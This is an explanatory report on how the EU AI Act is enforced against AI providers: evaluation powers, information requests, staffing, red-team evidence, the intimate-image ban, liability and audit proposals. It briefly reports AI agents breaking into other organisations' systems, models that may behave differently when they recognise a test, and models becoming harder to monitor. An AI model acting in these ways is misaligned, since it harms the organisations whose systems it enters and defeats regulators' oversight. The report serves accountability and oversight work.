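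Regulators' questions can indicate where they may next raise the standard of evidence. According to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about models escaping human control, how well people can monitor models, and AI that helps to improve itself. A provider whose safety case depends on reading its model's reasoning should expect questions about whether that method still works.

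### Documents, model access and fines

The Commission formally holds the powers over general-purpose models and has been able to use them since 2 August 2026.

| Power | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| Article 91 | Demand documents and information |
| Article 92 | Evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, if documents are not enough to judge compliance or it needs to investigate a systemic risk |
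| Article 93 | Require a provider to comply, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Article 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how these powers work in practice. The Commission can request access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it. Its evaluators can also inspect and change the model's state while they interact with it, which they would need to do to check whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test. Their access can equal that of the provider's own employees.

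The Commission must specify the access it wants and the deadline, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. The provider may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. Otherwise the provider could learn which prompts the evaluators used and prepare the model for the next test.

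When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This includes contracts with competitors of the provider being evaluated, which the Code's definition of independence does not mention. Such contracts do not automatically exclude an expert. Excluding everyone who has one would rule out many of the people who have tested frontier models, because developers hired them to do it. A provider can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

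In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including stopping a provider from making a model available. It needs only an initial finding that the provider broke the Act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also evaluate models before release. The implementing regulation does not clearly confirm this, and it could not extend the Act to testing that Article 2(8) excludes.

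Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes that contain only evidence. Twenty-one days is about 15 working days, fewer than the 20 the Code suggests for a single evaluation. A provider that lacks a convincing test when the findings arrive will have trouble running one in time, though it can ask for an extension.

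The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine. Each investigative step, such as a request for information, restarts that period. The total cannot exceed ten years unless a court case suspends the period. For a continuing breach, the period begins only when the breach ends. A signatory would therefore be wise to keep its records of key decisions for at least ten years, just as it must keep its technical documentation.

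National authorities impose the Article 99 fines for high-risk systems. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaching a provider's duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Large companies face the higher of the two amounts and small ones the lower. A toolmaker with a turnover of €5 million would therefore risk up to €150,000 for failing to test its product properly and up to €50,000 for misleading a regulator about the tests.

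### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. Two days later, Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported a statement that supports that date. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported the requests on 1 September, which may be why some accounts give a later date.

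Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but she told Euractiv that they included some developers of the most advanced models. She said the Commission left out some providers because it had already been in close contact with them. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Boursorama's figure of "dozens" of companies probably includes them.

The safety questions covered:

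- cybersecurity and physical protection, including how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model;
- how much access developers give outside evaluators;
- what developers do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how developers monitor the use of a model after release.

These questions are mainly about practices, so a provider could not answer them with benchmark scores alone. To answer the second convincingly, it would need a record of who tested which version, for how long and with what access.

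The AI Office also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, as Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October. Constantin (2026), summarising the Euronews article in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, writes that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. The AI Office judged those documents insufficient.

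The Commission's later questions suggest what may have been missing. In November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how they had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. A company can describe one incident in detail without answering any of these questions.

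A formal request also has legal consequences that voluntary disclosure lacks. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that fails to comply or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. According to Euractiv, if a company ignores the first request, the Commission sends a second and can fine the company only if it ignores that one too. A provider should still answer the first request carefully, because a misleading answer to it can lead to a fine.

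### Who would do the checking

Stan reported in July 2026 that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people. In an earlier reply to the European Parliament, quoted by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Virkkunen said that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. The figures of 36 and over 40 may come from different dates or ways of counting. Either way, a few dozen people are responsible for the safety of all the most capable models on the EU market.

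Critics consider 36 officials too few. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission to raise the number to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), an article on a Czech technology site. The article predicts that enforcement will for now depend mostly on complaints. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, also reports criticism within the EU of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

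In June 2026 the Commission appointed the 60 members of the scientific panel that helps the AI Office, whose expertise includes frontier AI and technical auditing (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Mätzler adds that the Office now has a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. But panel members also have other jobs, and they could examine a model for a particular evaluation only after the Commission appointed them to it.

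The AI Security Institute's four-day test of GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that preparation may matter as much as staff numbers. The AI Office would gain little from access to a model's weights if it had no comparable test ready.

### How much testing is enough, and who decides

Neither the Act nor the Code specifies how many attacks or hours of testing are enough, so each provider decides when to stop. A legal minimum would make files easier to compare and prevent providers from presenting a few hours of testing as a red-team exercise. However, a provider could meet a minimum number of attacks with near-identical prompts, and a number that suits a hiring tool would be meaningless for biological weapons. A better rule would require each provider to decide before testing what would make it extend the exercise. It could commit, for example, to extending a two-week exercise if testers find a new type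 of failure in the last three days, and an auditor could check whether it did so.

The provider also sets the acceptable level of risk first, under Article 9 for high-risk systems and Measure 4.1 of the Code for models. Regulators can disagree later, under Article 82 or Article 93, but only case by case and after people have begun using the product. Supporters of this arrangement can point out that providers know their products best and that a fixed legal limit would quickly become outdated. The obvious objection is that the company choosing the limit profits from the release, while most of the people at risk have no say.

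Regulators could narrow this gap without setting every threshold themselves. If the AI Office published anonymised ranges of the thresholds that providers use for the same risk, a company with an unusually lax threshold would have to explain it. The Office could draw these ranges from the Model Reports it already receives, but there are so few providers that it would be hard to hide which company had chosen which threshold.

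### The ban on intimate-image systems

Under one of the Act's newest rules, whether a provider may sell a system depends on the quality of its safeguards. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies to any AI system, high-risk or not, and a breach can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover.

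A provider breaks the ban if its system is intended to produce such material. General image generators are harder cases. The ban covers them if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" outcome without significant technical modification, and if the system also lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse.

Orrick describes the required safeguards as "reasonable, proportionate and effective". The word "effective" is not in the law, but effectiveness still matters because the safeguards must "reliably prevent" the outcome. The European Parliament and Council explain in recital 12 that safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. The recital therefore seems to allow for some successful attempts, though the article itself could be read more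 strictly.

Red-team evidence is relevant to each part of this test. If ordinary users' prompts repeatedly produce the banned material, the outcome is reproducible. If testers succeed only after retraining the model to remove its safeguards, the provider can argue that the testers made a significant technical modification. To show that it corrects misuse, the provider needs records of when it learned of each method of misuse and when it fixed the problem.

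The law sets no acceptable success rate. Suppose users of an image service make a million attempts a month to create such images and the safeguards stop 99.9% of them. About 1,000 attempts would still succeed, each with a potential victim. A court might consider that rate good for the technology and still find that the service does not "reliably prevent" the harm. The provider would have a better case if it had blocked each successful method within days and competitors' safeguards performed no better.

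Testers checking whether a system generates intimate images of adults can use pictures of people who have given explicit and specific consent, since the ban covers only images made without it. Employees may be a poor choice because they might not feel free to refuse. Consent does not solve the problem for child abuse material, so testers depend on a legal defence in the country where they work.

### Whether candid records create liability

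A company's lawyers may worry that an injured person will use a red-team report in court, because the report lists the product's weaknesses. The revised Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 makes that worry more pressing because it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

Under the directive, a claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim for compensation plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include test reports and logs. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. If the company does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the claimant shows that the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that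 kind of harm. The company can rebut either presumption.

Suppose an AI triage system wrongly gives a patient low priority and the delay causes lasting harm. A report showing that testers had found this error before release would help the patient's case. But if the company destroyed or withheld the report, it would face a presumption that the system was defective, and if it had never run the test, it would have little evidence to rebut that presumption.

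The directive does not require claimants to prove fault, so evidence that the company knew about a weakness matters less than in a negligence case. The evidence still matters because a company can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, and it cannot use that defence if its own testers found the defect.

Many harms from a hiring tool fall outside the directive, which covers injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data files, but not a lost job opportunity. A rejected applicant would more likely sue the employer for discrimination. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whom the employer hired, but that a court may consider an employer's complete refusal to provide information. If the tool's maker kept no fairness test results,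 the employer may therefore struggle to answer such a claim.

Knowledge matters more for fines on model providers, because Article 101 requires the Commission to show that they acted intentionally or negligently. An engineer's email warning of a weakness could help the Commission prove negligence if nobody acted on it, but would help the provider if it was followed by a fix, a new test and a reasoned decision.

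Candid records probably protect a provider if it acts on them and otherwise expose it to legal risk. That risk comes mainly from releasing a product with a known serious weakness and no good explanation, which the Act is also meant to discourage.

Under the implementing regulation, anyone who voluntarily supplies documents for formal proceedings accepts that the Commission may give the accused provider access to them. Normally only the provider's outside lawyers and experts can see the unredacted versions, but a researcher who depends on that provider for access to its models may still hesitate to submit damaging evidence.

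### Whether checklists reward paperwork

A company can have complete paperwork for a dangerous product. This is more likely when a checklist covers whether a document or test exists but not what it shows, as the checklist by Buscemi and colleagues does for robustness to attack. A small company with a safer product may also leave gaps in its paperwork because it can't afford the staff that a large company hires to fill in forms.

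Checklists are still useful for finding omissions. The mistake is to treat the number of completed items as a measure of safety.

Regulators can make test records harder to fake by repeating a random sample of the tests. Suppose a provider reports 200 test runs and has misreported ten of them in ways that a repeat would reveal. If the regulator repeats 20 runs, it has about a 66% chance of finding at least one of the ten. If it repeats 50, the chance is about 95%. The provider cannot know which runs the regulator will choose, so even a small team can discourage false reporting.

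This method cannot reveal a test the provider left off the list, and a rerun may differ from the original by chance because AI responses vary. The regulator would therefore need the provider's complete record of runs and a rule for how large a difference counts as suspicious. It would also need the model version the provider tested, which the provider may no longer be running.

### Proposals for frontier AI audits

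In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. Joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, they want the EU to build the capacity to check such declarations routinely, for instance on computing power and evaluation results. If the answers to the August requests fall short, they want the Commission to use its full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market.

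Checking the computing power used to train a model could show whether the provider should have notified the Commission under the 10²⁵ threshold. Checking evaluation results would require access to the model, which the Commission can now demand. The letter's main request is therefore for staff and equipment more than for new legal powers. A developer could object that each check gives more people access to valuable secrets and that a regulator with limited capacity should concentrate on the riskiest models.

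According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. Officials on site could see tests that never reach the final file and learn about a bad result before the company decides how to present it. They would also be present during internal testing, where the Hugging Face breach began.

The proposal has several problems. Many leading laboratories are in the United States, where EU officials have no authority to enter a company's premises without its consent. Officials who work beside the same engineers for months may come to share their assumptions, so the EU would have to rotate them. If a team saw a release go ahead and did not object, the company could later cite the team's silence as approval. Permanent four-person teams at even five laboratories would need 20 officials, more than half of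 a unit of 36.

Martino Lena thinks access is necessary but not sufficient. The public taxonomy she proposes would be much cheaper than permanent teams and would help outsiders compare companies. But a developer could disclose a weak standard and keep using it, and someone would still have to check that the developer followed its published standard.

As a less intrusive option, the AI Office could combine these ideas by asking a provider to register its planned tests and thresholds before a major evaluation, then sending independent experts to repeat a random selection of the tests afterwards. The registered plan would show whether the provider had changed its criteria or left out a test. The implementing regulation already provides for the experts, but neither the Act nor the Code requires providers to register their tests in advance, so for now registration would depend on the provider's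 cooperation.
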